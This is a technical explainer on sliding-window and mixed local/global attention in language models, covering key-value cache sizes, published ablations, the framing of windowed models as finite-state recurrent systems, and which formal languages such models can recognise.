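The next table shows the same calculation for other layouts, again assuming that all layers store entries of the same size. Some of the models could not actually process a text of 131,072 tokens.

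| Layout | Share of full cache, 8,192 tokens | Share of full cache, 131,072 tokens | Part of remaining cache in global layers, 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1, W = 4,096 (Gemma 2) | 75.0% | 51.6% | 97.0% |
| 1:1, W = 128 (gpt-oss) | 50.8% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| 3:1, W = 2,048 (Marin Mochi) | 43.8% | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| 5:1, W = 1,024 (Gemma 3) | 27.1% | 17.3% | 96.2% |
| 39 + 9, W = 128 (MiMo-V2-Flash) | 20.0% | 18.8% | 99.6% |
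| 60 + 10, W = 128 (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | 15.6% | 14.4% | 99.4% |
| All local, W = 4,096 (Mistral 7B) | 50.0% | 3.1% | none |

For long texts, the saving depends almost entirely on the ratio. As the text grows, the share approaches 1/(r + 1), which is 16.7% for a ratio of 5:1. In the worked example, reducing the window from 1,024 to 128 would lower the share only from 17.3% to 16.7%. The window matters more for short texts, where the local layers hold a sizeable part of the cache.

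Interleaving therefore slows the cache's growth but does not stop it. At a ratio of 5:1, doubling the length of a long text almost doubles the cache. Only the last layout in the table limits the cache's size.

Real models can depart from these percentages because their local and global layers often store different amounts of data per token. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) gives the dimensions of Gemma 4 31B. A local layer stores 16 heads with 256 numbers each, and a global layer stores four heads with 512 numbers each. At two bytes per number, keys and values together take 16,384 bytes per token in a local layer and 8,192 in a global one.

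Example:

In Gemma 4 31B, the key-value cache for the 50 local layers stops growing at 1,024 tokens, when it takes up 0.84 gigabytes. The ten global layers add 81,920 bytes to the cache for every token.

| Text length | Local layers | Global layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 tokens | 0.84 GB | 0.84 GB | 1.68 GB |
| 32,768 tokens | 0.84 GB | 2.68 GB | 3.52 GB |
| 262,144 tokens | 0.84 GB | 21.47 GB | 22.31 GB |

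The windowed layers hold most of the cache in texts shorter than about 10,000 tokens, but the global layers hold almost all of it at the model's full context of 262,144 tokens. If the windowed layers also kept every token, the cache would take up 236 gigabytes at that length, and the windows reduce it to about 9% of that. The figure would be 17% if every layer's entries were the same size, but the global layers have smaller entries.

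*Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* shows how to further reduce the growing part of the cache. Gemma 4's global layers use the same learned weights for keys and values, so their cache contains duplicated information. Storing that information once reduces the global cache for 32,768 tokens from 2.68 gigabytes to 1.79, without changing the windowed layers.

MiMo-V2-Flash also gives its global layers smaller entries, with four stored heads against eight in the windowed layers. Xiaomi puts the saving at nearly a factor of six, which is what a 5:1 ratio of windowed to global layers suggests. The factor would be about 5.3 (48 ÷ 9) if the full-attention version gave all 48 layers the dimensions of the nine global ones, and about 9.7 for long texts if each layer kept its own dimensions. Claimed savings are therefore hard to compare unless developers describe the full-attention version they used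 as a baseline.

Global layers also limit the time saved on attention, because they run no faster than before. Jiang and colleagues measured a doubling of speed at 16K tokens with a window in every layer. For texts of 8,192 tokens, *Graphical einops* estimates that a windowed layer could run 32 times faster in gpt-oss-120b and 7.1 times faster in Gemma 4 31B. If all layers took equally long under full attention, attention as a whole would run about 1.9 times faster in gpt-oss-120b and 3.5 times faster in Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's overall speedup is larger, even though its window is eight times longer, because a smaller share of its layers is global.

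### How developers chose the ratio and the window

Developers test such choices by training versions of a model that differ in one respect, a method called ablation. Google DeepMind compared layouts using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Changing the ratio of local to global layers had little effect on perplexity, even at 7:1. In two 2-billion-parameter models, one with a 1:1 ratio and one with 3:1, the researchers could shorten the window considerably without making predictions worse.

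They also measured memory in a 2-billion-parameter model with a text of 32K tokens. The cache added 60% to the memory the model itself needed when all layers were global, but less than 15% with a ratio of 3:1 and a window of 1,024. The formula above gives roughly 16%, so the measured saving is close to the saving calculated from the layout.

A 5:1 ratio appeared to do almost no harm in these results, but perplexity is an average over all tokens, and nearby text is often enough to predict the next one. A model could lose much of its ability to find a detail 20,000 tokens back while its perplexity changed only slightly.

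Xiaomi tested this more directly with versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. One version had only global layers, while the others mixed local and global layers, with windows of 128 or 512 tokens. All versions were trained the same way, on 250 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192 and then 40 billion in sequences of 32,768, followed by fine-tuning on long texts and reasoning.

Xiaomi also tested a learned attention sink, which gpt-oss uses as well. Softmax normally forces a head to distribute all its weight among the tokens it can read, and a short window may contain nothing relevant. The sink adds one learned number s per head to the denominator:

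a(n, m) = M(n, m) · exp(qₙ·kₘ / √d) ÷ (exp(s) + Σᵢ M(n, i) · exp(qₙ·kᵢ / √d))

The weights on the tokens now add up to less than one, and the sink absorbs the rest.

Example:

In the first section's example, "she" had a window of two tokens, with weights of 0.27 for "that" and 0.73 for "she". With s = 1, the sink adds 2.72 to the denominator. The weights fall to 0.16 and 0.42, and the sink gets the remaining 0.42. The output drops from 1.46 to 0.84.

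Xiaomi measured the scores below, and higher scores are better. MMLU and BBH test general knowledge and reasoning, and the other four tests use long texts.

| Test | All global | W = 128, no sink | W = 128, sink | W = 512, sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| BBH | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| GSM-Infinite | 12.3 | – | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| NoLiMa | 49.7 | – | 51.2 | 38.5 |
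| RULER, 32K tokens | 89.4 | – | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| MRCR | 32.5 | – | 34.4 | 19.6 |

Without the sink, the mixed model scored lower than the all-global model on most of the general tests, but higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (36.9 against 34.2). With the sink and a window of 128, it matched or beat the all-global model on every test in the table. After fine-tuning for reasoning, it averaged 46.3 on three difficult tests of mathematics, coding and science, against 42.4 for the all-global model.

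The weak results for the longer window are surprising, because a layer with a window of 512 tokens could learn to ignore all but the nearest 128. The problem must therefore lie in what the model learned. Xiaomi hypothesises that a very short window leaves distant text entirely to the global layers, whereas a longer one makes this division less clear. It cautions that the results may depend on the model's size, data and training. Marin and Meta have since chosen windows of 2,048, so other developers do not seem to consider 128 the best choice in general.

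Sirovatka and colleagues justify Trinity's layout by reporting that, together with a gate on the attention output, it helped the model recover its performance in fewer training steps when they moved to longer texts.

The Google and Xiaomi tests compared mixed models with each other or with all-global ones. Every version kept some global layers, so good results at 5:1 or 7:1 are weak evidence of how a model with none would perform.

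### What is known about closed models

Developers of closed models generally do not publish the number of layers, the window size, the ratio or the cache size. They usually do not say whether their models have windowed layers.

OpenAI describes the alternation of windowed and full layers in its gpt-oss model card as "following GPT-3", so it had used the pattern in a closed model by 2020. This does not show what its current closed models use. Google DeepMind writes that it designed Gemma together with its closed Gemini models, but does not say whether Gemini has the same mix of layers.

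Outsiders who need figures for very large models have to extrapolate. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) scales gpt-oss-120b up to a hypothetical model with five trillion parameters and 96 layers, keeping its alternation of windowed and full-attention layers and its window of 128 tokens. In the simulation, removing the windows doubled the part of attention time that grows with the text, from 0.39 to 0.77 milliseconds per step. Storing 128 heads per layer instead of 16 multiplied that part by eight. Even a correct guess about a closed model's windows would therefore leave much of its attention time unknown.

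A model's advertised context length does not reveal its attention pattern either. Mistral 7B had a theoretical span of 131K tokens using only sliding windows, and the mixed models from 2026 in the table above have similar or greater advertised lengths. An outside body would need the developer to disclose a closed model's architecture to find out whether it has any global layers.

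## In what sense is a windowed model a finite-state recurrent system?

A model is a finite-state recurrent system if it computes each new state from only the previous state and the current token, its state stays within a fixed size however long the text gets, and each number in the state takes up a fixed number of bits.

A model with a window in every layer meets all three conditions, but so does almost any language model whose operator limits the length of the text. The label is therefore less informative than it sounds.

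### The cache as a ring buffer

Afzal, Bick and colleagues (2026), in *Raven*, derive the recurrence for one attention head in one layer. They treat the head's cache as a matrix S with W rows, or slots. Each slot holds the key and the value of one token, and each of these has d entries, so a slot holds 2d numbers. Token t goes into slot

mₜ = 1 + ((t − 1) mod W)

where "mod" gives the remainder after division. With W = 4, tokens 10 and 14 both go into slot 2, because 9 and 13 both leave 1 when divided by 4.

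Let eₜ be a column of W numbers with a 1 in place mₜ and zeros elsewhere, and let uₜ be the key and value of token t joined into one vector. The update is then

Sₜ = (1 − eₜ) ⊙ Sₜ₋₁ + eₜuₜᵀ

The symbol ⊙ means that each row of the matrix is multiplied by the matching entry of the column. The first term copies every slot except one, which it sets to zero. The second term writes the new token into that slot. The head then applies softmax attention to the W slots, which gives the same output as masking everything outside the window.

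Example:

The text is "Mary said that she" from the first section, with W = 2.

| Step | New token | Slot it goes into | Slot 1 afterwards | Slot 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | 1 | Mary | empty |
| 2 | said | 2 | Mary | said |
| 3 | that | 1 | that | said |
| 4 | she | 2 | that | she |

After step 4, the slots hold "that" and "she", the two tokens that produced the output of 1.46 in the first section. (At step 1, the model has to ignore the empty slot.)

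Afzal and colleagues conclude that windowed attention is exactly a state-space model with a state of size W × 2d, where W is the window size (M in their notation). This is right for the update, hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, where the matrix A keeps or erases whole slots. It is less exact for the output, because an ordinary state-space layer multiplies its state by a matrix C, whereas the windowed layer compares a query with every stored key and applies a softmax.

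In a ring buffer, the slot number depends on t, so strictly the state must also include a counter that runs from 1 to W. *CyFA* (2026) instead uses a queue, which needs no counter. At each step, every entry moves one place along, the new entry takes the first place and the last one drops out. *ABC* (2021), a paper on attention with bounded memory, had already described the window this way. The two forms give the same output because a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms, but the ring buffer avoids moving thousands of entries for every token.

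### From one layer to the whole model

Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, start from the opposite end, with the recurrent network. They let the hidden state be a matrix H instead of a single vector, with one row for each stored token:

x′ₜ, Hₜ = f(xₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the vector that enters the layer at token t, and x′ₜ is the vector that leaves it. The number of rows is a function g(t), and the choice of g decides what kind of model this is:

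- g(t) = 1 gives an ordinary recurrent network;
- g(t) = t gives a transformer with full attention, which they call an unbounded multi-state RNN;
- g(t) = min(t, k) gives a bounded multi-state RNN, which needs a rule for dropping a row once it has k of them.

A sliding window is the bounded case with k = W and the rule "drop the oldest".

Token t enters the bottom layer, which updates its cache and passes a vector to the next layer, and so on to the top. The caches after token t therefore depend only on the caches after token t − 1 and on token t. Together, the caches form one state for the whole model, and the probabilities for the next token also depend only on the previous state and the current token.

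Representing those probabilities requires a slightly richer automaton than the bracket checker in the first section. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) defines a language model as finite-state if some finite automaton with probabilities on its transitions assigns each string the same probability as the model does. A model with a window in every layer meets this definition if it uses finite precision. It still does when tokens are sampled randomly, because chance affects only which token comes next, and that token and the current state determine the new state.

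The recurrence describes what the model computes, but the hardware may do the work in another order. In training, the hardware processes all positions at once. It can also read a long prompt in chunks, and Jiang and colleagues suggest chunks as long as the window. Oren and colleagues say their argument also applies to software that recomputes the keys and values instead of caching them.

A model can have bounded memory without using a window. Oren and colleagues took models trained with full attention and, whenever the cache was full, dropped the entry that received the least attention from the current token. With 512 entries instead of 4,096, perplexity on full-length books stayed within 0.4 points of the full model's. Only 73–76% of the retained entries were recent tokens, and the first token stayed in the cache to the end. The resulting model is finite-state, yet it can attend directly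 to the first token however long the text gets. In a model with L layers and a window of W tokens in each, information can travel at most L(W − 1) tokens. Windowed models are therefore a special case of finite-state models in which reach is limited as well as storage.

### How large the state is

The full cache of Mistral 7B's first version takes up about 0.54 gigabytes, or 512 mebibytes, as calculated in the previous section. The model has 32 layers with 4,096 slots each, and each slot holds 2 × 1,024 numbers of 16 bits, so the state has 32 × 4,096 × 2,048 × 16 = 4,294,967,296 bits.

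That many bits can take 2^4,294,967,296 different values, a number with about 1.3 billion digits, whereas the bracket checker had three states. Nobody could list the states of Mistral 7B or draw its transitions, so an inspector can't examine it the way engineers examine small automata.

The model can reach only a tiny fraction of these states. Because its reach is 131,040 tokens, the last 131,041 tokens, including the current one, determine everything in its caches (leaving aside token positions, discussed below). Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token takes about 15 bits to specify. All 131,041 take about 1.96 million bits, or 245 kilobytes, and the cache is about 2,200 times as large.

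Counting only plausible text reduces the number of states further. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) treats a language model that can read at most K tokens as a Markov chain of order K, a random process in which the last K tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are about Tᴷ possible contexts, but most are gibberish. If only b tokens can sensibly follow at each point, the number falls to about T·bᴷ⁻¹. If b were 20, a value chosen only for illustration, the number of plausible states for Mistral 7B would still have about 170,000 digits.

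### Can a windowed layer manage with less memory?

There is a limit to how far a program can compress the cache, even though the text that determines it is much smaller. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) proves that any algorithm that reproduces windowed attention must use memory of the order of d·W bits, even if it is allowed small errors and a one-in-ten chance of failure. The result assumes that d is at least of the order of the logarithm of the text's length. Storing the window's keys and values takes memory of the same order, so the bound is tight. For full attention, the corresponding figure is n·d, where n is the number of tokens so far.

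The proof turns the attention algorithm into a way of sending a message:

1. Alice has a table of W × d random-looking bits. Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which.
2. Alice feeds the algorithm W tokens. Their keys point in almost perpendicular directions, which she and Bob have agreed in advance, and their values are the rows of her table.
3. She sends Bob the contents of the algorithm's memory and nothing else.
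4. Bob feeds in one more token, whose query is a large multiple of the key for the row he wants. Almost all the attention weight goes to that row, so he can read his bit from the output.

A known theorem shows that Alice's message must be on the order of W·d bits long for Bob to succeed reliably. The message was the algorithm's memory, so the memory must be at least that large.

Example:

With W = 4, Bob's window holds three of Alice's rows and his own token. His query has a dot product of 5 with the key he wants and 0 with the other three. The weight on the wanted row is e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 3) = 148.4 ÷ 151.4, or 0.98. If the bit he wants is 1, the output is at least 0.98. If it is 0, the output is at most 0.013, even if Alice's other two rows both have a 1 in that place.

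Haris and Onak define the window unusually, setting the scores outside it to zero, so older values still contribute a little to the output. But all the older values in their proof are zero, so the same argument works for an ordinary window.

The bound applies to a single attention operation that must work for arbitrary keys and values. In a real model, fixed weights compute the keys and values from tokens, so a program could store 245 kilobytes of text for Mistral 7B and rebuild every cache from it, but it would have to process 131,041 tokens to produce each new token. The proof rules out a general method of compressing a windowed layer's cache, but it doesn't establish how much of the cache a particular trained model needs. Haris and Onak list savings for typical inputs as an open question.

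### Global layers and maximum context

A model with even one global layer fails the second condition, because that layer's cache keeps growing. In Oren and colleagues' notation, the windowed layers have g(t) = min(t, W) and the global layers have g(t) = t. Nearly all the 2026 models with windowed layers in the previous section also have at least one global layer, so they fail. A model that combined only windowed and state-space layers would meet the condition, because both have states of fixed size.

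In practice, though, every model has some limit on the length of its text. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that any deterministic language model that reads strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, similarly show that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with on the order of Tᴷ states. Neither argument depends on the attention pattern, so both cover full attention.

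The number of states a model can have is a poor guide to the size of its cache, as two versions of Mistral 7B show. The later version uses full attention over a context of 32,768 tokens, and about 490,000 bits are enough to specify any text that fits in that context. The earlier version uses a sliding window and can depend on a stretch of text that takes 1.96 million bits to specify, assuming the same vocabulary. The full-attention model therefore has far fewer possible states, although its cache can grow to eight times the size of the windowed model's.

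Oren and colleagues considered and rejected this argument. They acknowledge that developers train language models with a fixed context length and that the models often perform poorly beyond it. But the models can process any number of tokens, as long as memory allows, without dropping anything from their state. A bounded multi-state RNN is defined by dropping entries, so Oren and colleagues class language models as unbounded.

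With a fixed context limit, both full-attention and windowed models are finite-state, but only the windowed model's state stays bounded when nobody limits the text. A full-attention model keeps every earlier token separately, up to its limit. An operator can raise that limit without changing the model's weights or mask, though the output may get worse. A laptop is similar: it is a finite automaton because its memory is finite, but its owner can add memory without redesigning it. A windowed model stops accumulating entries after W tokens, so adding memory does not enlarge its state.

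| Model, with finite precision | Entries per layer after N tokens | Finite-state with no limit on the text? | Finite-state with a maximum context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | N | no | yes |
| Local and global layers | W in local layers, N in global layers | no | yes |
| Window in every layer | at most W | yes | yes |
| Window in every layer, plus G pinned initial tokens | at most W + G | yes, if positions stay bounded | yes |
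| State-space or linear attention in every layer | a state of fixed size | yes | yes |

Operators can also impose a window on a full-attention model. Meng and Li (2026), in *Metronome*, studied speech models that listen and respond continuously, so the cache grows throughout a call. They ran Qwen3-Omni-30B, which uses full attention, on one GPU with 96 or 128 simultaneous five-minute calls. In 14 of 20 runs, the caches filled the available memory and the model stopped producing tokens. When they kept only the first few and the most recent tokens of each call, none of 20 runs failed.

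This took little new code because the serving software, vLLM, could already discard entries behind a window, though only for models whose configuration specified one. Meng and Li enabled the feature for models without that setting and pinned the initial tokens.

The same weights can therefore run as a bounded or an unbounded system. Whether a deployed model is finite-state depends on how the operator runs it as well as on the published architecture.

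### Entries are copied and dropped, never rewritten

A windowed model has bounded memory, like a recurrent network, but updates it differently. In a classical recurrent network, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and f can change every number in the state at every step. A windowed layer keeps each entry unchanged for W − 1 steps and then discards it.

Example:

The values of the four tokens in "Mary said that she" are 10, 4, 0 and 2. A simple recurrent layer halves its state at each step and adds the new value, which gives 10, 9, 4.5 and 4.25. "Mary" still contributes 1.25 to the final state, but the layer can't separate that contribution from the rest. A sliding-window layer with W = 2 ends with the exact values of the last two tokens, 0 and 2, and no information about "Mary".

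Afzal and colleagues place existing designs on a scale according to how they write to memory. A window writes to a single slot, chosen only by the time step. A state-space model writes to every slot at every step. *ABC* also spreads each token over several slots. Afzal and colleagues' own model, Raven, uses the current token to select a few slots and leaves the others unchanged, so an entry can survive until a later token is assigned to its slot. *Gated Slot Attention for Efficient Linear-Time Sequence Modeling* (2024) points out that a window may need to be large to compensate for what its rule discards.

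There is also a difference in how far a computation can continue. A classical recurrent layer feeds its own state back into itself, so the same number can go through f again with every token, without limit. A windowed layer computes each new key and value from the vector that arrives from the layer below. Its old entries affect only what it passes upward. Each time information moves from an old token to a new one inside the network, it therefore also moves up a layer, and after L layers it has nowhere left to go. (A token that the model writes does go back in at the bottom.)

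This is why a windowed model loses all information from beyond its reach, whereas a recurrent network with a single bit of state can store one fact indefinitely. It also affects which languages a windowed model can recognise and how long a chain of hidden computation it can run, so the comparison with recurrent networks, though accurate for memory, is misleading for computation.

### Positions and recomputed caches

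The derivation so far has ignored token positions. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which encode distances by rotating each query and key through an angle proportional to the token's position. If the cache stores these rotated keys, the key for a word at position 100 differs from the key for the same word at position 1,000,000, so the contents of the cache may never repeat.

This does not break the equivalence. Shifting every position in the window by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the model behaves the same, apart from rounding. Two caches that always lead to the same behaviour count as one state. A designer could also store the keys unrotated and rotate each one according to its age when the model reads it.

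Other ways of handling positions complicate the finite-state description. A model that looks up each position in a learned table has a maximum length with or without a window, because the table has a fixed number of entries. If a model always keeps its first tokens in memory, their distance from the current token keeps growing, so the state includes a number with no upper limit.

Oren and colleagues dealt with growing distances by renumbering the tokens in the cache. They kept gaps of up to 10 positions between neighbouring entries and replaced any larger gap g with ln(ln(g)), so a gap of 1,000 became about 1.9. The positions in a cache of 512 entries therefore span at most 5,110. Models run this way processed 70,000 tokens, and perplexity stayed within 0.5 points of its level on shorter texts.

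Recomputation also changes what information a model can retain. When a conversation gets too long, an application may cut off the oldest text and have the model build a new cache from the rest. Even if the new cache has as many entries as a ring buffer, it lacks the information from older tokens that the ring buffer's entries can hold.

Example:

Suppose a model with three layers and W = 4 is processing token 14. With a ring buffer, information from as far back as token 5 can affect the output. If the application instead rebuilds the cache from tokens 11 to 14, nothing before token 11 can affect the output directly. For Mistral 7B, the limit is 131,040 tokens back with the ring buffer and 4,095 tokens back with the rebuilt cache. Only the first layer's cache entries are the same in both cases, because each depends on its own token alone.

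Meng and Li avoided recomputation because of the processing it requires each time the application rebuilds the cache. When an application does use recomputation, the model is still finite-state, with the retained text as its state.

That changes if the application saves the text it cuts and can return it to the model later. Schuurmans showed that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged, could exactly simulate a universal Turing machine when connected to an external memory it could read and write. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any algorithm. The model read only a bounded prompt at each step, so a windowed model could replace it if it followed the same prompts reliably.

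## What can a model compute if it sees only a window?

A model with a window in every layer can answer a question about a text only if the answer depends on just the last part of the text, up to some fixed length. It can't tell whether a very long text began with a particular word, or whether a switch flipped long ago is still on. A small recurrent network can do both. The windowed model regains some of this ability when it generates text and reads its own output.

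Li and Cotterell worked out the exact limits by matching each attention pattern to a logic. Their models have no information about token positions and work in fixed precision, so every number takes one of finitely many values. A model reads a whole string and an end marker, then answers yes or no. It recognises a language, which is a set of strings, if it answers yes for exactly the strings in that set.

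### Temporal logic

A formula in linear temporal logic is true or false at each position of a string. The simplest formulas name a token, such as "the token here is a". Longer ones combine these with "and", "or" and "not", or use operators that refer to other positions:

- Y φ ("yesterday") is true if φ is true at the position just before this one;
- P φ ("past") is true if φ is true at some earlier position;
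- φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ is true at some earlier position and φ is true at every position in between.

A string belongs to the language of a formula if the formula is true at the end marker.

Example:

The string is "abcb".

| Formula | a | b | c | b | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | true | false | false | false | false |
| Y a | false | true | false | false | false |
| P a | false | true | true | true | true |
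| b S a | false | true | true | false | false |

At the end marker, only P a is true. There is an a somewhere in the string, but it isn't the last token, and a c has appeared since.

An attention head can compute Y by reading only the preceding token. A head can compute P by reading all earlier tokens, giving weight only to those where φ is true, and detecting whether there are any. The feed-forward part of each layer computes "and", "or" and "not", because these involve one position at a time. Each operator nested inside another needs a further layer.

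Li and Cotterell also proved the converse, that these models recognise only languages their logic can express. Models with global attention in every head recognise exactly the languages expressible with P. Models whose heads read only the preceding token recognise exactly those expressible with Y, and models with both kinds of head recognise those expressible with P and Y together.

### Local, global and mixed attention

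A formula with r nested Ys depends on at most the last r tokens. The languages definable with Y are therefore the definite languages, where membership depends only on a suffix of fixed length. In a model with L windowed layers, that length is at most the reach, L(W − 1), so the restriction matters only for longer texts.

The language "the first token is a" is not definite. If one string starts with a, another starts with b, and the same run of b's follows both, a windowed model must give the same answer for both once the run exceeds its reach. Global attention can tell them apart with the formula P(a and not P(anything)), which is true if some earlier position holds an a and has nothing before it.

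The result is reversed for the property "the last token is a". A windowed model can express it with just Y a, but a model with global attention can't express it, because without positions it can't distinguish the last token from the rest.

Example:

The strings "aba" and "ab" both contain an a and a b, so no formula with a single P separates them, even though only "aba" ends in a. A formula with two nested Ps can, because only "aba" has an a that comes after a b. But no formula with two nested Ps separates "ababa" from "abab". For any number of nested Ps, repeating "ab" enough times gives a pair of strings, one ending in a and the other in b, that no formula with that many nested Ps can separate.

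So neither kind of attention can replace the other, and a model with both can do more than a model with only one. For example, it can use P(b and Y a) to find an a immediately followed by a b. More generally, it can recognise any language in which membership depends only on which short substrings occur and how the string begins and ends. The bracket checker in the first section recognises one such language. It accepts a non-empty string if the string starts with "(", ends with ")" and contains neither "((" nor "))".

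Even the mixed model cannot recognize brackets nested two deep. The pair "()" leaves the depth unchanged whether one bracket is already open or none is, so a window that falls inside a long run of "()()()" is not enough to determine the depth. P doesn't help, because in a long string the depth has already gone both up and down many times. The model must track which change came last, which S can express but no combination of P and Y can.

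### Why the shortest window can do the most

Li and Cotterell proved that models whose local heads read only the preceding token (W = 2) can recognise strictly more languages than models with any longer window, with or without global heads.

A head with W = 3 reads the two preceding tokens but can't distinguish their order. It reads one a and one b at the end of both "aba" and "ab", so it can detect an a among the last two tokens but not whether the last token is an a. A head with W = 2 reads only one earlier token, so it doesn't have this problem.

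Two qualifications limit what this means for real models. Replacing one head that reads k earlier tokens with heads that read one can take up to k layers, so the longer window may do more in a network of fixed depth. Position information can also remove the shorter window's advantage. If each token carries a label saying whether its position is odd or even, a head at an even position can pick out the preceding token from the last two by selecting the one labeled odd. Common position encodings are related to such labels, but Li and Cotterell note that the connection is exact only for a variant that developers don't normally use.

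### Tests on artificial strings and on ordinary text

Li and Cotterell trained small transformers, with five layers and eight heads, on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. In the mixed models, half the heads were local. They trained each version 15 times, using five random seeds with each of three learning rates. The table covers models without position encodings and gives the greatest length up to which the best run made no mistakes. A zero means every run made mistakes even at the shortest test length.

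| Strings that … | Local, W = 2 | Mixed, W = 2 | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| end in a | 500 | 500 | 74 |
| end in ab | 500 | 500 | 64 |
| begin with a | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| have an a and, anywhere later, a b | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| contain ab | 0 | 500 | 85 |
| consist of ab repeated | 0 | 500 | 132 |
| nest brackets at most two deep | 0 | 126 | 320 |
| have an a with only a, b or d before it and only c or d after it | 0 | 114 | 100 |

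The first six rows match the theory exactly. No model reached length 500 on the last two, which need S. Longer windows did worse, as predicted. With W = 3, the purely local model recognised strings ending in *a* only up to length 42.

Li and Cotterell write that mixed attention generalised best on the two hardest languages, but their results support this for only one of them. In the last row, a mixed model with W = 3 reached 455. On nested brackets, the best mixed model reached 174, compared with 320 for global attention, and a purely local model with W = 5 had a higher average accuracy (98.4%) than any mixed model (at most 89.7%).

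With rotary position embeddings, the purely local model with W = 5 made no mistakes on nested brackets at any length up to 500, even though its five layers reach back only 20 tokens and so can't detect an error earlier in the string. The test strings evidently didn't include cases that would expose this limit. A perfect score in these tests therefore doesn't prove that a model can solve the task in general, and a failure shows only that training didn't find a solution.

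Rotary embeddings also let purely local models with longer windows recognise strings that end in *a*, but didn't do the same for global attention. They made the mixed models with W = 2 worse on repeated *ab*, reducing the greatest error-free length from 500 to 314.

The researchers then trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small design on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They tried windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 earlier tokens. Under all three position encodings they tested, the best model was a mixed one whose local heads attended only to the preceding token. Its perplexity was 69.7, 15.2 or 11.5 points lower than the global-only model's, depending on the encoding. With the longest windows, the mixed model sometimes did no better than global attention alone.

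At least one global-only model must have had a perplexity above 70, so these models were weak, and Li and Cotterell describe the experiment as a sanity check. Xiaomi's much larger test also favoured a shorter window, but the shortest window tested was 128 tokens.

### Remembering a single bit

A flip-flop stores one bit. The input "set" turns it on, "clear" turns it off and "wait" changes nothing. The question is whether it is on after the last input.

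Example:

A model with three layers and W = 4 can reach back nine tokens. Two strings begin with "set" and "clear" respectively, and each continues with nine "wait" tokens and an end marker. At the end marker, the model can draw only on the "wait" tokens, so it gives the same answer for both strings. The same would happen with the first version of Mistral 7B after 131,040 "wait" tokens, even though its cache can hold more than four billion bits.

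A recurrent network needs one bit of state, hₜ. It sets hₜ to 1 after "set" and to 0 after "clear", and copies hₜ₋₁ after "wait". Computing parity, whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, also needs only one bit. The network flips the bit at every 1 and leaves it unchanged at every 0.

A state-space layer can do the same if its coefficients depend on the token. In the update hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, "wait" needs A = 1 and adds nothing, "set" needs A = 0 and adds 1, and "clear" needs A = 0 and adds nothing. For parity, the layer could start its state at 1 and multiply it by −1 at every 1 in the input, but not if its design keeps A positive.

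So although a windowed model is a finite-state system, as the previous section explained, it is much weaker than finite automata in general. After any long enough input, the state of an automaton for a definite language no longer depends on its starting state. The flip-flop lacks this property, because "wait" preserves both of its states however often it occurs.

Global attention doesn't solve this problem in Li and Cotterell's setting. Their test for whether an automaton is beyond the mixed model is whether it has two states such that one string leads from the first to the second, another leads back, and a third leaves both unchanged. These strings are "(", ")" and "()" for nested brackets, and "set", "clear" and "wait" for the flip-flop. Parity also meets this condition, since "1" leads in both directions and "0" changes nothing.

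The table shows what each design can recognise in a single pass, with fixed precision and no position information. The local heads have W = 2.

| Question about the string | Local only | Global only | Mixed | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the last token a? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Is the first token a? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it contain ab? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Does it nest brackets correctly, at most two deep? | no | no | no | yes |
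| Is the flip-flop on? | no | no | no | yes |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | no | no | no | yes |

On these tasks, the recurrent network does better than every type of transformer, windowed or not, and mixed models come closest.

### When the model reads its own output

A windowed model can keep a bit by writing it again before it leaves the window. Suppose a model receives the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 and writes the parity so far after each one. The text becomes "1 odd 1 even 0 even 1 odd". To write each answer, the model needs only the latest input and the previous answer, so W = 2 is enough. It could run any finite automaton this way by writing the automaton's state after each input.

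Usually, though, a model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything. If the prompt is longer than the model's reach, information from the beginning is lost by then, and the model can't recover it by writing more.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) shows what a model can compute when it can generate any number of tokens but each new token depends on only the last s tokens. If s is at least the length of the input, the model can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a tape of about s cells. The window size limits the memory available for the computation, but not its running time.

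The simple half of the proof shows that a Turing machine can imitate the model by storing the last s tokens, computing the next one and erasing the oldest. For the other half, Li and Wang use the window as a queue. At each step, the model reads the oldest token in the window, takes its current state from the newest token and writes a token containing the new symbol and state. The oldest token then drops out.

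Example:

A model with s = 4 computes the parity of "1 0 1 1". It starts in the state "even".

| Step | Window | Oldest token | State before | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | even | odd |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, odd | 0 | odd | odd |
| 3 | 1, 1, odd, odd | 1 | odd | even |
| 4 | 1, odd, odd, even | 1 | even | odd |

After four steps, the model has read every input token once, and the last token it wrote is the answer. If there were a fifth input token, the first would already be outside the window before the model wrote anything.

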